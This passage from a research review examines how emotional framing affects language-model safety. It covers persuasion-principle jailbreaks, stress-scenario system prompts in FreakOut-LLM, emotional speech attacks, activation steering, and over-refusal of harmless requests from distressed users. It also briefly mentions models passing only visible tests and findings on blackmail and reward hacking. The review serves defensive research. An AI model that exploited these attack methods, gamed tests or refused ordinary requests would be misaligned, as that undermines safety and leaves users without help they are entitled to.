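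The matching is closer for some principles than for others. The example for unity changes little except who is asking. Commitment had the largest effect, and its example adds an exchange in which the model first explains a related procedure. The later request may have succeeded because of the earlier agreement, the extra turn or the chemistry already in the conversation.

Meincke and colleagues caution against treating the table as a general ranking of the principles, because effects varied substantially with how they worded each principle. Running the same prompt 500 times gives a precise rate for that prompt, but not for the principle behind it. The average rates also aren't typical of harmful requests, because the researchers used a pilot test to choose substances for which models neither always refused nor always complied. This left room for persuasion to have an effect.

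None of the seven principles is emotion, but researchers could adapt the design to test it. They could write two versions of a prompt in which the same family member makes the same request for the same reason, once in distress and once calmly. They would need several such pairs to distinguish the effect of distress from the effect of one particular story.

An earlier paper, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested the same seven persuasion principles on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. The requests asked the model to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. The model complied 33.3% of the time with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasion prompts. For the insult request, the unity control began with the user saying that few people understood their feelings, and the model complied only 2% of the time. It complied 19% of the time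 when the user simply asked for the insult. Emotional disclosure may have made the model more cautious, although the two prompts differed in other ways too. The result may also be specific to insults, since there is good reason not to insult a user who feels misunderstood.

A second control can test why a technique works. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a tactic in which the user makes a large request, is refused and then makes a smaller one. The experiment used nine models, 60 requests and 16,200 conversations, and pairs of language models from different families judged the responses. In one control, the small request opened the conversation, and in another, it followed the refusal of a large request on an unrelated topic.

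On seven models, an unrelated refusal did not increase compliance, so the tactic's success depended on the smaller request being a concession. On Anthropic's two largest Opus models, an unrelated refusal did increase compliance, which accounts for part of the tactic's effect there. A test of emotional appeals could use a similar control, in which the user describes an equally upsetting plight unrelated to the request. If this worked as well as the relevant plight, the model would be responding to the emotional content and not to the reason given for the request.

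### Evidence on newer models

EmoAgent's results come from models available in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may respond differently. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so their team had to make its prompts subtler, for example by placing time pressure among routine details. EmoAgent's heavily emotional style is easy to recognize, so it might make a newer model more likely to refuse.

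In an October 2026 paper, Miao and colleagues found that emotion increased refusals of harmless requests on both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but these are small models from earlier generations. No research paper appears to isolate the effect of emotion in harmful requests on models released since mid-2026, although developers may have run such tests.

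## Experiments that set an emotional context before the request

Emotional priming gives the model no reason to comply, so persuasion is unlikely to explain any increase it causes in the attack success rate. FreakOut-LLM, the largest experiment of this kind, took its priming texts from research on whether frightening stories make models answer questionnaires as an anxious person would.

### Anxious texts, biased answers and questionnaires

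Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave twelve models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire. They kept the six whose answers stayed consistent when the researchers reordered the options and rephrased the items. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote short texts about things that would make them anxious, along with neutral texts stating a fact, such as the origin of the chocolate chip cookie. All six models scored as more anxious after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

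Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the texts made the models more biased. One question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab on Uber, and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The question didn't contain the answer, so choosing either person counted as biased. In a regression that accounted separately for the questionnaire score, anxious texts and neutral ones, such as a paragraph about cookies, both increased bias over no text, by indistinguishable amounts. Without the neutral texts for comparison, the researchers could have attributed the anxious texts' effect to anxiety. Higher anxiety scores were associated with slightly more bias beyond the effect of the texts.

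FreakOut-LLM took its texts from *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025). Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, where 45 or more indicates high anxiety in people. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no text beforehand, 67.8 after a first-person account of a traumatic event, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the account. The researchers use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores and don't claim that GPT-4 feels anxious.

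Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, repeated the experiment on four other models and found the same rise and fall. They also asked models to predict how a person would score after reading each kind of text, and three models from developers other than OpenAI predicted the direction and size of both changes. This fits the simpler explanation that a model's answers only continue the text it has read. Schulz and Scheuber add that it doesn't rule out a state resembling anxiety, because a model that had one would give the same answers.

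Finding out whether a frightening story makes a model less safe requires sending it harmful requests.

### FreakOut-LLM

Kuznetsov and colleagues did this with ten models, five of which they downloaded and five of which they reached through the developers' online services. The system prompt contained one of thirteen scenarios:

- **Stress (five):** a combat ambush, a desert patrol, a hurricane, a home invasion and a highway collision
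- **Relaxation (six):** calming scenes and exercises, such as a tropical beach and an autumn walk
- **Neutral (two):** the legislature and vacuum-cleaner texts

In each case, the researchers sent one of 520 AdvBench requests, unchanged, to one model under one scenario and generated one response at a temperature of 0.7. They also sent every request without a system prompt to measure the baseline rate.

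The judge was the HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for this task. It counted only unambiguous compliance as a success. It received the request and the response but not the scenario, so a frightening scenario could affect its verdict only by changing the response. The main comparison covers 72,800 cases.

| System prompt | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |
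| Relaxation | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |

The odds ratio for stressful text compared with neutral text was 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 1.99). Relaxation text made no detectable difference (p = 0.84), so there is no sign that it protects a model.

The effect is small in absolute terms. About 26 of every 1,000 requests succeeded after a stress scenario, compared with about 16 of every 1,000 after a neutral one, a difference of about 1 percentage point. EmoAgent's emotional rewriting raised the success rate on open models by about 24 percentage points, but it was tested with different models, requests and judges.

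Kuznetsov and colleagues call the effect small to medium, using a standard measure called Cohen's d. They calculated it from the odds ratio:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

An odds ratio of 1.67 gives d = 0.28. Because the formula uses only the odds ratio, d would also be 0.28 if stress raised the success rate from 30% to 42%. A reader who sees only the label "small to medium" can't tell whether stress adds one or twelve more successes per hundred requests.

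### Neutral text or no text?

The paper's headline figure, a 65% relative increase in success rate, compares stress texts with neutral texts. The increase relative to no system prompt is smaller, about 44%, because the neutral texts had a lower success rate than no system prompt. The corresponding odds ratios are 1.67 relative to neutral texts and 1.46 relative to no system prompt. Kuznetsov and colleagues' own regression, which adjusts for differences between models, gives an odds ratio of 1.37 relative to no system prompt, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.75.

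Both comparisons are legitimate. Neutral text is the better control for emotion, while the comparison with no prompt measures how much riskier a model becomes when someone adds a stress scenario to an empty system prompt. Quoting 65% for that increase overstates the risk.

The choice of comparison matters even more for individual models. Kuznetsov and colleagues published each model's rate with no prompt, its percentage-point change from neutral to stress, and its odds ratio for stress compared with neutral text. The neutral and stress rates below are calculated from these figures, and the implied numbers of successes add up exactly to the published totals of 164 and 679.

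| Target model | No prompt (%) | Neutral (%) | Stress (%) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.12 | 1.25 | 3.77 | 3.09 (1.73–5.54) |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.54 | 0.87 | 2.27 | 2.66 (1.31–5.38) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 2.21 (0.49–9.96) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.65 | 2.17 (1.02–4.63) |
| Command R7B | 0.96 | 1.83 | 3.15 | 1.75 (1.06–2.90) |
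| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.50 | 1.64 (0.95–2.85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.40 (0.29–6.75) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.12 | 6.44 | 8.69 | 1.38 (1.04–1.83) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.46 | 2.50 | 3.23 | 1.30 (0.83–2.03) |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.80 (0.15–4.37) |

On Qwen3-8B, the success rate under stress was three times the rate with neutral text and almost twice the rate with no prompt. On Gemma 3 12B, the rate under stress was higher than with neutral text but lower than with no prompt, so whether stress made the model less safe depends on the comparison. Compared with no prompt, neutral text lowered the rate on both of these models but nearly doubled it on Command R7B. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Command R7B's baseline rate comes from only five successes.

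Stress had a statistically significant effect on five of the ten models. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B together account for almost half of the extra successes. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models by their sensitivity to stress.

Unemotional system prompts can affect safety too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept each jailbreak prompt fixed and changed only an ordinary system prompt describing a personality. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any of these system prompts. If the effects of unemotional prompts can differ this much, testing two neutral texts gives only a weak estimate of the effect of neutral text in general.

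A frightened user would normally express fear in a message, not in the system prompt. Miao and colleagues put the emotion in the user's message and found that this didn't increase compliance with harmful requests. On Qwen3-8B, the compliance rate was 1.56% for plain requests and 0.52% for emotional ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was zero for both. In FreakOut-LLM, both models were more compliant under stress.

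The results don't necessarily conflict. Miao and colleagues used a range of emotions and much shorter texts, and their validation set had only about 128 harmful requests. Even if none of 128 requests succeeds, the true success rate could be above 2%, so the test could easily have missed an increase the size of the one Kuznetsov and colleagues found. Still, an effect found with stories in the system prompt may not occur when users say how they feel.

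### Does more distress mean more compliance?

Kuznetsov and colleagues report that a model's measured psychological state "strongly predicts" attack success, which is a stronger claim than saying that stress scenarios raise the success rate. The finding suggests a dose-response relationship, in which a model becomes more likely to comply as its distress score rises.

The evidence comes from the five downloadable models, the only ones the researchers could score on the questionnaires. Nine of the thirteen scenarios also had a long version, which made 22 texts. For each text, the researchers averaged the models' scores on each of five questionnaires and compared these averages with the success rate over 2,600 requests. The correlation was at least 0.70 in size for every questionnaire, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The depression questionnaire had the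 strongest correlation, at 0.755.

However, all ten stress texts have depression scores above the overall average, and all twelve relaxation and neutral texts have scores below it. The stress texts also have a higher average success rate, 3.68% against 2.49%. These differences between the two groups produce a strong correlation even if depression score and success rate are unrelated within each group.

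Recalculating the correlation within each group shows that this is what happened. The correlation between depression score and success is about −0.12 among the ten stress texts and about −0.26 among the other twelve, so texts with higher depression scores did not tend to have higher success rates in either group.

The other questionnaires give no more support to a dose-response reading. Within the stress group, the correlation with success is −0.30 for general anxiety, −0.08 for stress overload and −0.78 for momentary anxiety. The fifth questionnaire measures resilience, so a strong negative correlation would support the claim, but the value is only −0.06. The −0.78 is weak evidence that anxiety makes a model safer, because the momentary anxiety scores barely differ between the stress texts and the ten texts tell only five stories.

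Comparing two of the stories makes the problem easier to see:

| Stress text, long version | Depression score | General anxiety score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert patrol | 1.26 | 1.16 | 2.85% |
| Combat ambush | 1.19 | 1.02 | 4.54% |

The scores are in standard deviations from the average over the whole experiment. The patrol story scored higher for distress on both scales but had the lowest success rate of any stress text. The long version of the autumn walk, a calming text, had a higher success rate of 3.04%. Ben-Zion and colleagues had also found that the patrol story produced the highest anxiety score from GPT-4.

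Kuznetsov and colleagues noticed that the patrol story didn't fit the pattern. They suggest the mix of emotions matters more than the intensity of any one, citing the ambush story's combination of high depression and anxiety, but the patrol story scored higher on both. They acknowledge that five stress scenarios are too few to map how success changes with emotional arousal.

A regression on 59,800 individual queries found that all five questionnaire scores predicted success, but it doesn't solve the problem either. A model's score depends on the scenario and not on the harmful request, so thousands of queries share a small number of scores. The regression also left out the label marking each text as stressful or not, so a score that only identified the stressful texts would have appeared to predict success. That label correlates with success at about 0.83, more strongly than any questionnaire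 score does.

The groups still differ, with nine of the ten stress texts having higher success rates than every relaxation and neutral text. Ten texts with similar scores are also too weak a test to rule out a dose-response relationship. For a correlation of −0.12, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to +0.55, even if all ten texts count as independent. But the high correlations that Kuznetsov and colleagues report provide almost no evidence for such a relationship beyond the difference between the groups.

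### Distress or danger?

The stress texts all express distress and describe physical danger, and the relaxation and neutral texts do neither, so either feature could have made the difference. A model might refuse less often after reading about danger, whatever emotion the text conveys. For example, a request for dangerous information might look less out of place after an account of an ambush than after vacuum-cleaner instructions.

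The relaxation texts are also vivid and personal, like the stress texts, but they had almost the same success rate as the neutral texts, so vivid writing alone doesn't explain the effect of stress. However, the relaxation texts don't recount an event, and the experiment had no calm or uneventful first-person story. Because the stress texts combine storytelling, distress and danger, the experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

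Violence between people doesn't seem to be essential to the attack. On the downloadable models, the two military stories and the home invasion averaged a success rate of 3.7%, compared with 3.6% for the hurricane and the highway collision. This comparison can't separate the effects of distress and danger, though, because people in hurricanes and car crashes are in danger too.

If stress texts work because of their violent or dangerous content, they might raise the success rate more for requests about weapons or physical harm than for requests about fraud. Kuznetsov and colleagues don't report results by type of request. A more direct test would use a distressing text without physical danger, such as an account of a bereavement, and an unemotional account of a battle.

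The answer would affect what developers should do. If distress weakens refusals, a bereavement chatbot could be at risk, and developers should include conversations with grieving and frightened users in safety training. If danger weakens them, a system that summarizes accident reports in flat official language could also be at risk, and training on emotional conversations might not help.

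## Why emotional text might weaken a refusal

FreakOut-LLM showed that frightening stories can make models slightly more compliant, but did not show why. There are four plausible explanations, and they make different predictions.

The *helpfulness explanation* is that training rewards a model for helping people, and a distressed user appears to need help more. This is an example of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. If this explanation is correct, describing a plight will raise compliance only when the answer would relieve it, and stating the same need calmly will work about as well. Models will also answer harmless requests more readily when the user is distressed.

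The *training-gap explanation* is that safety training includes few harmful requests in emotional language, which would be a case of mismatched generalization. If so, other unusual wording should also weaken refusals, and training on emotional examples should remove the effect.

The *internal-shift explanation* is that a model represents emotion in the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, and that these numbers also affect refusal. If so, researchers should be able to change the refusal rate by altering these numbers, with no emotional text in the prompt. They should also be able to cancel the effect of emotional text by reversing the change it makes to these numbers.

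The *confounding explanation* is that refusals weaken because of something that accompanies the emotion, such as a new topic, extra length, a different register or an extra instruction, and not because of the emotion itself. If so, unemotional text matched on these features should work equally well.

The training-gap and internal-shift explanations could both be true, since the first explains why a model has the weakness and the second explains how the weakness operates when the model runs.

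### Speech with the words held constant

Speech is a good test of confounding because a synthesizer can change the emotion in a voice without changing the words. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) synthesized 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities each. They gave the recordings to ten models that accept audio and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was unsafe.

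Emotion had no consistent effect. On eight of the ten models, the average unsafe rate was higher for emotional recordings than for neutral ones, but on five of those eight the difference was less than a percentage point. On SALMONN 7B, the rate fell from 34.2% for neutral recordings to 26.9% for emotional ones. Averaged over all ten models, the change was almost zero. Stronger emotion didn't reliably raise the unsafe rate either. Within the emotion that had the highest unsafe rate on each model, the most intense recordings had the highest rate on only two models.

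On MiniCPM-o-2.6, the unsafe rate was 3.3% for neutral speech and 16.9% for very angry speech. The words were the same in both, so topic and wording can't explain the difference, but the unusual acoustic features of very angry speech might.

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) found much larger effects on Qwen2-Audio. They used 95 harmful requests and the same synthetic voice for five styles of delivery.

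| Delivery | Successes out of 95 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |

Qian and Li suggest that safety training may include too little emotionally intense speech, but they also consider it possible that the model treats a distressed voice as a sign of a crisis. Attacks in fast speech, which needn't be emotional, succeeded nearly as often as attacks in panicked speech. The gap was 6.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to +20 if the two conditions are treated as independent samples. The similar success rates fit the first explanation, because unfamiliar delivery seems to matter more than emotion.

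They report 44 successes for emotional speech and 11 for emotional wording. But no single delivery succeeded more than 38 times, and 44 is also the number of requests for which at least one of six deliveries succeeded. If both counts of 44 are the same, emotional speech had six chances at each request, and the comparison with emotional wording may be unfair.

Feng and colleagues also tested Qwen2-Audio and found almost no effect, with unsafe rates of 1.2% for angry speech and 1.5% for neutral speech. The two experiments used different synthesizers, requests and judges, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

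### Emotion or instructions?

Text experiments on other kinds of task show how easily an instruction can be mistaken for an emotion. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) tested small Qwen 3.5 models on coding problems that have no honest solution, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time. A model could honestly say that the task is impossible, or dishonestly write code that passes only the tests it can see.

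In each conversation, the model received the problem, then feedback in one of eight emotional framings, then a short closing message. Usman ran 20 conversations per framing on the 0.8-billion-parameter version and searched the final answers for phrases associated with honesty or with shortcuts.

| Framing | Honest phrases | Shortcut phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 6 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 4 | 0 |
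| Shame | 2 | 0 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Pressure | 0 | 11 |

The shortcut phrases correlate more closely with the messages' instructions than with their emotions. In the pressure message, the user tells the model that a narrow shortcut is acceptable. The urgency and threat messages also direct the model's attention to the visible tests, which the other five messages don't mention. The shame message, though plainly emotional, produced no shortcut phrases. The search also counted "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut" as shortcut phrases, so a model could be counted as using one just by repeating the user's words. Usman concludes that explicit permission is a stronger trigger than general stress. The experiment is therefore better evidence of confounding than of an effect of emotion.

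Usman also compared the model's internal numbers under each framing with those under the calm one:

shift for a framing = average numbers under that framing − average numbers under the calm framing

Urgency produced the largest shift (41.0) and pressure the smallest (24.1), although pressure led to by far the most shortcut phrases. Usman measured these shifts at the end of the finished response, so they may reflect what the model had just written rather than what caused it to write that.

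To test whether the pressure shift causes shortcut-taking, Usman added it to the model's internal numbers while the model chose between a shortcut and another option. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the probability of choosing the shortcut rose from 51.8% to 58.7%. In the smaller version, it fell from 15.8% to 11.8%. The test used only four questions, and Usman reports no comparison with a random shift, so it doesn't establish an effect in either direction.

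Emotional text usually makes little difference to how accurately models answer ordinary questions. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed one emotional sentence from the user before each question in six standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The changes varied more on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

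Rewording the questions had a larger effect than adding an emotional sentence. On school maths problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% with no emotional sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one in front. Paraphrasing the problems lowered its score to between 88.4% and 93.5%. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request in an emotional style could therefore work partly because of the rewording.

Zhao and colleagues also compared emotional text written by people with text written by a model. Four graduate students and GPT-4o separately wrote sentences for the same medical questions, and Qwen3-14B had similar accuracy with both on 219 questions. This gives mild support to jailbreak studies that rely on model-written text, although the test covered one model and no harmful requests. The small changes in accuracy also make it less likely that emotional text weakens refusals by making models perform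 worse in general.

### Changing a model's internal numbers

The internal-shift explanation has the most direct experimental support. It comes from steering experiments, in which researchers add a chosen set of numbers to the numbers the model computes as it writes.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, based their experiment on two scales from psychology: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. They used 211,225 texts labelled by emotion and computed a vector (a list of numbers) for each emotion:

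emotion vector = average numbers for texts with that emotion − average numbers for neutral texts

They then found one direction along which these vectors differ in valence and another for arousal, and steered three models along each.

Steering towards higher arousal reduced refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 86.5% to 59.5% at moderate strength. It fell to about 5% at the highest strength, but at that strength arousal steering also made 29% to 71% of the model's outputs abnormal. The evidence from Qwen3-14B is cleaner because its refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 67.0% while less than 1% of its outputs were abnormal. Steering in random directions changed the refusal rate by no more than about 3 percentage points. Steering along valence had less consistent effects.

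Sun and colleagues intervened on the model, so their result shows that shifting it along the arousal direction can change how often it refuses. It doesn't show that emotional prompts produce that change. When they put sentences about misfortunes, such as a friend's death, before the requests, the model's internal numbers moved towards lower arousal and more unpleasant valence. Refusals increased by 30% with the sentence that caused the largest shift. This is only a correlation, and a jailbreak would have to reduce refusals, not increase them.

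The results for individual emotions are even harder to reconcile with the arousal account. Steering towards any of six emotions, including excitement, anger and fear, raised the refusal rate from 86.5% to between 92.5% and 98.5% at moderate strength. Under the arousal account, steering towards excitement should have reduced refusals, because Llama rates excitement as pleasant and highly aroused. One possible reason for the mismatch is that each emotion vector comes from comparing an emotion with neutral text, while the arousal direction comes from comparing emotions with each other. Emotional text in general might then strengthen refusals, but less when it is agitated than when it is calm.

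Sun and colleagues propose that arousal affects refusal through the words that typically open a response. The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers. Moderate steering towards higher arousal reduced the probability that the first word would be a typical refusal word from 89.6% to 65.4%.

They tested this by freezing the model's scores for 21 such words at their values for the first position. The refusal rate dropped from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect, so these words matter for refusal. But with them frozen, steering towards lower arousal still raised the refusal rate from 26.0% to 44.0%, an increase of 18 points, compared with 3.5 points without freezing. The test therefore doesn't show that arousal works mainly by changing the model's choice of these words as it writes.

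Sun and colleagues note that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, found a similar arrangement of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Miao and colleagues, the team also showed that manipulating emotion-related representations can change how often a model resorts to blackmail or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). This is causal evidence that the representations affect misbehaviour, but it doesn't show whether they affect refusals of harmful requests.

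Qian and Li found a more natural shift in Qwen2-Audio, where panicked speech moved the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal. Fast speech did too, so the shift isn't specific to emotion.

### When emotion makes a model refuse more

Of these experiments, EmoRSS, from Miao and colleagues, has the most closely matched emotional and comparison wording, and it found that distress increased refusals. Both versions of each request begin with a statement of feeling, one distressed and one calm. In one pair, for example, the user's stomach is either knotted with anxiety or at ease. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed versions an average of 2.73 points higher on a five-point distress scale.

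Distress raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 6.25% to 22.91% on Qwen3-8B and by 4 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. With about 128 requests per condition, the 95% interval for the increase on Qwen3-8B is roughly 8 to 25 points. Topic, length and register barely differed within each pair, so confounding is unlikely to explain the increase. The result counts against the helpfulness explanation, under which distressed users should get more help.

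In one refusal, a user who reported feeling distressed asked Llama how to construct a fictional story resembling a deception. The model declined and suggested a mental health professional, although it had answered the calm version of the same request. The distress may have triggered a response suited to a person in crisis but unrelated to the task.

EmoRSS is also the name of the method that Miao and colleagues developed to reduce this over-refusal. They first find the layer of the model where the internal numbers best distinguish refusals from compliant answers, then select 32 features in that layer that align most closely with the distinction. Next, they measure how these features change on average between the calm and distressed versions of the same request, and convert the change into a vector v. For a new emotional request, the method subtracts a multiple of v from the model's numbers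 h:

h′ = h − ρv

Subtracting the measured change at its natural size (ρ = 1) lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate for harmless emotional requests from 22.91% to 17.97%, compared with 21.09% for a random vector of the same size. Raising ρ to 20 for Llama and 10 for Qwen3-8B lowered the rate to 7.29% on both models.

On Qwen3-8B, the stronger setting raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.52% to 2.08% and lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 65.0% to 61.5%. On Llama, harmful compliance stayed at zero. However, Llama's 7.29% refusal rate is far below its 17.19% rate for *calm* harmless requests, so the method must have made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests in general, as well as undoing the effect of emotion. Miao and colleagues likewise caution that the stronger setting doesn't exactly cancel the natural shift.

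### How emotion could cause both errors

If emotional text made a model's decisions noisier, the model could answer more harmful requests and also refuse more harmless ones. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses if the score is above zero. In this invented example, scores average 2 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Without emotional text, the model would answer 2.3% of harmful requests and refuse 15.9% of harmless ones. If emotional text raised the standard deviation to 1.2 without changing the averages, the model would answer 4.8% of harmful requests and refuse 20.2% of harmless ones.

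Miao and colleagues found that distress moved harmless requests towards refusal on average, while harmful requests showed no consistent shift, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Emotion might instead affect two separate judgements, one about whether a request is harmful and one about whether to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some persuasive jailbreaks made a model represent a harmful request as harmless. Other jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal, in some cases while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) also found that attacks can suppress either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal without suppressing the other.

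*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different categories of refusal correspond to different internal directions. A desperate plea could therefore make a harmful request look justified, while a statement of anxiety could lead the model to refuse a harmless request in a supportive tone. To test this, researchers would need to measure both internal signals while varying only the emotion in the prompt.

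The two errors may also come from different kinds of text, such as the stories of danger in FreakOut-LLM and the anxious statements in EmoRSS.

### Separating the explanations

The training-gap explanation currently fits the increases in harmful compliance best. Fast and whispered speech worked nearly as well as panicked speech on Qwen2-Audio, and EmoAgent succeeded more often when its prompts had more odd spelling and punctuation. This evidence is indirect, because neither experiment changed a model's safety training. The internal-shift explanation is plausible because steering can change refusals, but emotional wording has so far tended to move text models towards refusal.

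The helpfulness explanation has less support. It can't easily explain priming, where the story gives no reason to help. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes a related test with 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the prosocial and self-serving versions equally often. The test used one model and no emotional text, so helpfulness could still explain why direct pleas work.

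A single experiment could separate these three explanations. Researchers would add one of four texts to each harmful request and compare the results with those for a control, a calm, ordinary text of the same length on an unrelated topic. The table shows which texts each explanation predicts will raise compliance above the control.

| Added text | Helpfulness | Training gap | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
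| A plight the answer would relieve, told with distress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same plight, told calmly | Yes | No | No |
| An unrelated plight, told with distress | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calm text in an equally unusual style | No | Yes | No |

The unrelated plight would also need a calm version, to rule out an effect of its topic. On an open model, the researchers could then reverse the internal shift caused by the distressed texts and see whether the refusals returned. A random shift of the same size would serve as the control.

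## Designing a test battery for emotional attacks

An experiment with four added texts could show why one plight weakens refusals. To make a claim about emotional attacks in general, a tester needs a *test battery*, a fixed set of requests and added texts to run in full on every target model. Two benchmarks from 2026 are useful guides to building one, although neither was designed to test emotion.

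### Two benchmarks as guides

MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 shows how to pair measurements. Maple and colleagues tested each model with and without an attack. They used twelve known attacks, each contained in a single message, and left one out of the results because their judge couldn't handle it. They call the difference between the two conditions the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate without an attack − safe-response rate under attack

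Both rates come from the same requests, so the gap can't arise because one condition had easier requests than the other.

The gap averaged 7.57 points but varied widely between models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses with the attack than without it. They may have recognized the harmful request, misunderstood the transformed prompt, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Transforming harmless requests in the same way would test the last possibility, and Maple and colleagues say they may do something similar in future.

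Attacks based on role-play and templates drew unsafe responses most often, 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks that encoded or perturbed the request. Maple and colleagues withhold the individual attacks to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning models to them. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results whether any of the attacks used emotion.

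The second benchmark shows how to vary the style of a request. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful tasks from AILuminate, the MLCommons prompt collection that Maple and colleagues also used. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite the tasks in five styles: a cyberpunk tale, bureaucratic prose, a fragmented text for interpretation, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. They tested 31 models and had three language models vote on whether each response was unsafe.

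The original tasks succeeded 3.84% of the time. The rewritten ones succeeded 55.14% of the time overall (the abstract gives 55.75%), from 36.83% for the memoir to 64.68% for the theological debate. Rates for individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

An emotional battery could use the same structure, with fear or guilt in place of theology. But besides changing the style, each rewrite in this benchmark hides the harmful goal and gives the model a scholarly task that leads it back to that goal. Galisai and colleagues describe no control that changes only one of these features, so the 51-point gap can't be attributed to style alone. Stating the request openly in the same theological language would have shown how much the style contributed.

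Results from different batteries aren't comparable. Gemma 4 31B was safer under attack in the MLCommons benchmark, but 68.4% of the rewritten tasks succeeded against it in the other benchmark. The two used different attacks, requests and judges, and Galisai and colleagues told their judges to mark uncertain cases as unsafe.

Galisai and colleagues used three of their target models as the judges, and one of these, DeepSeek-V3.2, also wrote the rewrites. Maple and colleagues instead excluded any model from being a target if it had helped create the attacks or judge the responses. They broke this rule once by mistake, with Qwen 2.5 7B, and disclosed it. A test battery for emotional attacks should follow the same rule, because a model may respond unusually to text it wrote and may judge its own answers leniently.

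### Choosing and pairing the base requests

A base request belongs in the battery only if answering it would clearly violate a stated policy, such as the developer's usage rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks. Ten of these were about political activities. They judged that answering one of the ten would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. A high success rate on borderline or harmless requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Borderline requests are especially unsuitable for testing emotional attacks, because a user's distress might be a good reason to answer them.

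Borderline requests also add noise. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts across tries. Copyright requests were by far the least stable. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same verdict, whereas none of the 15 self-harm requests was this unstable.

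The target model should also refuse each request at baseline. A tester could send every candidate ten times and keep those that the model refuses every time. A request that succeeds 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of passing this screening, so the tester needs fresh responses to measure the baseline rate. Reusing the screening responses would always give a baseline of zero, and any later chance success would look like an effect of emotion.

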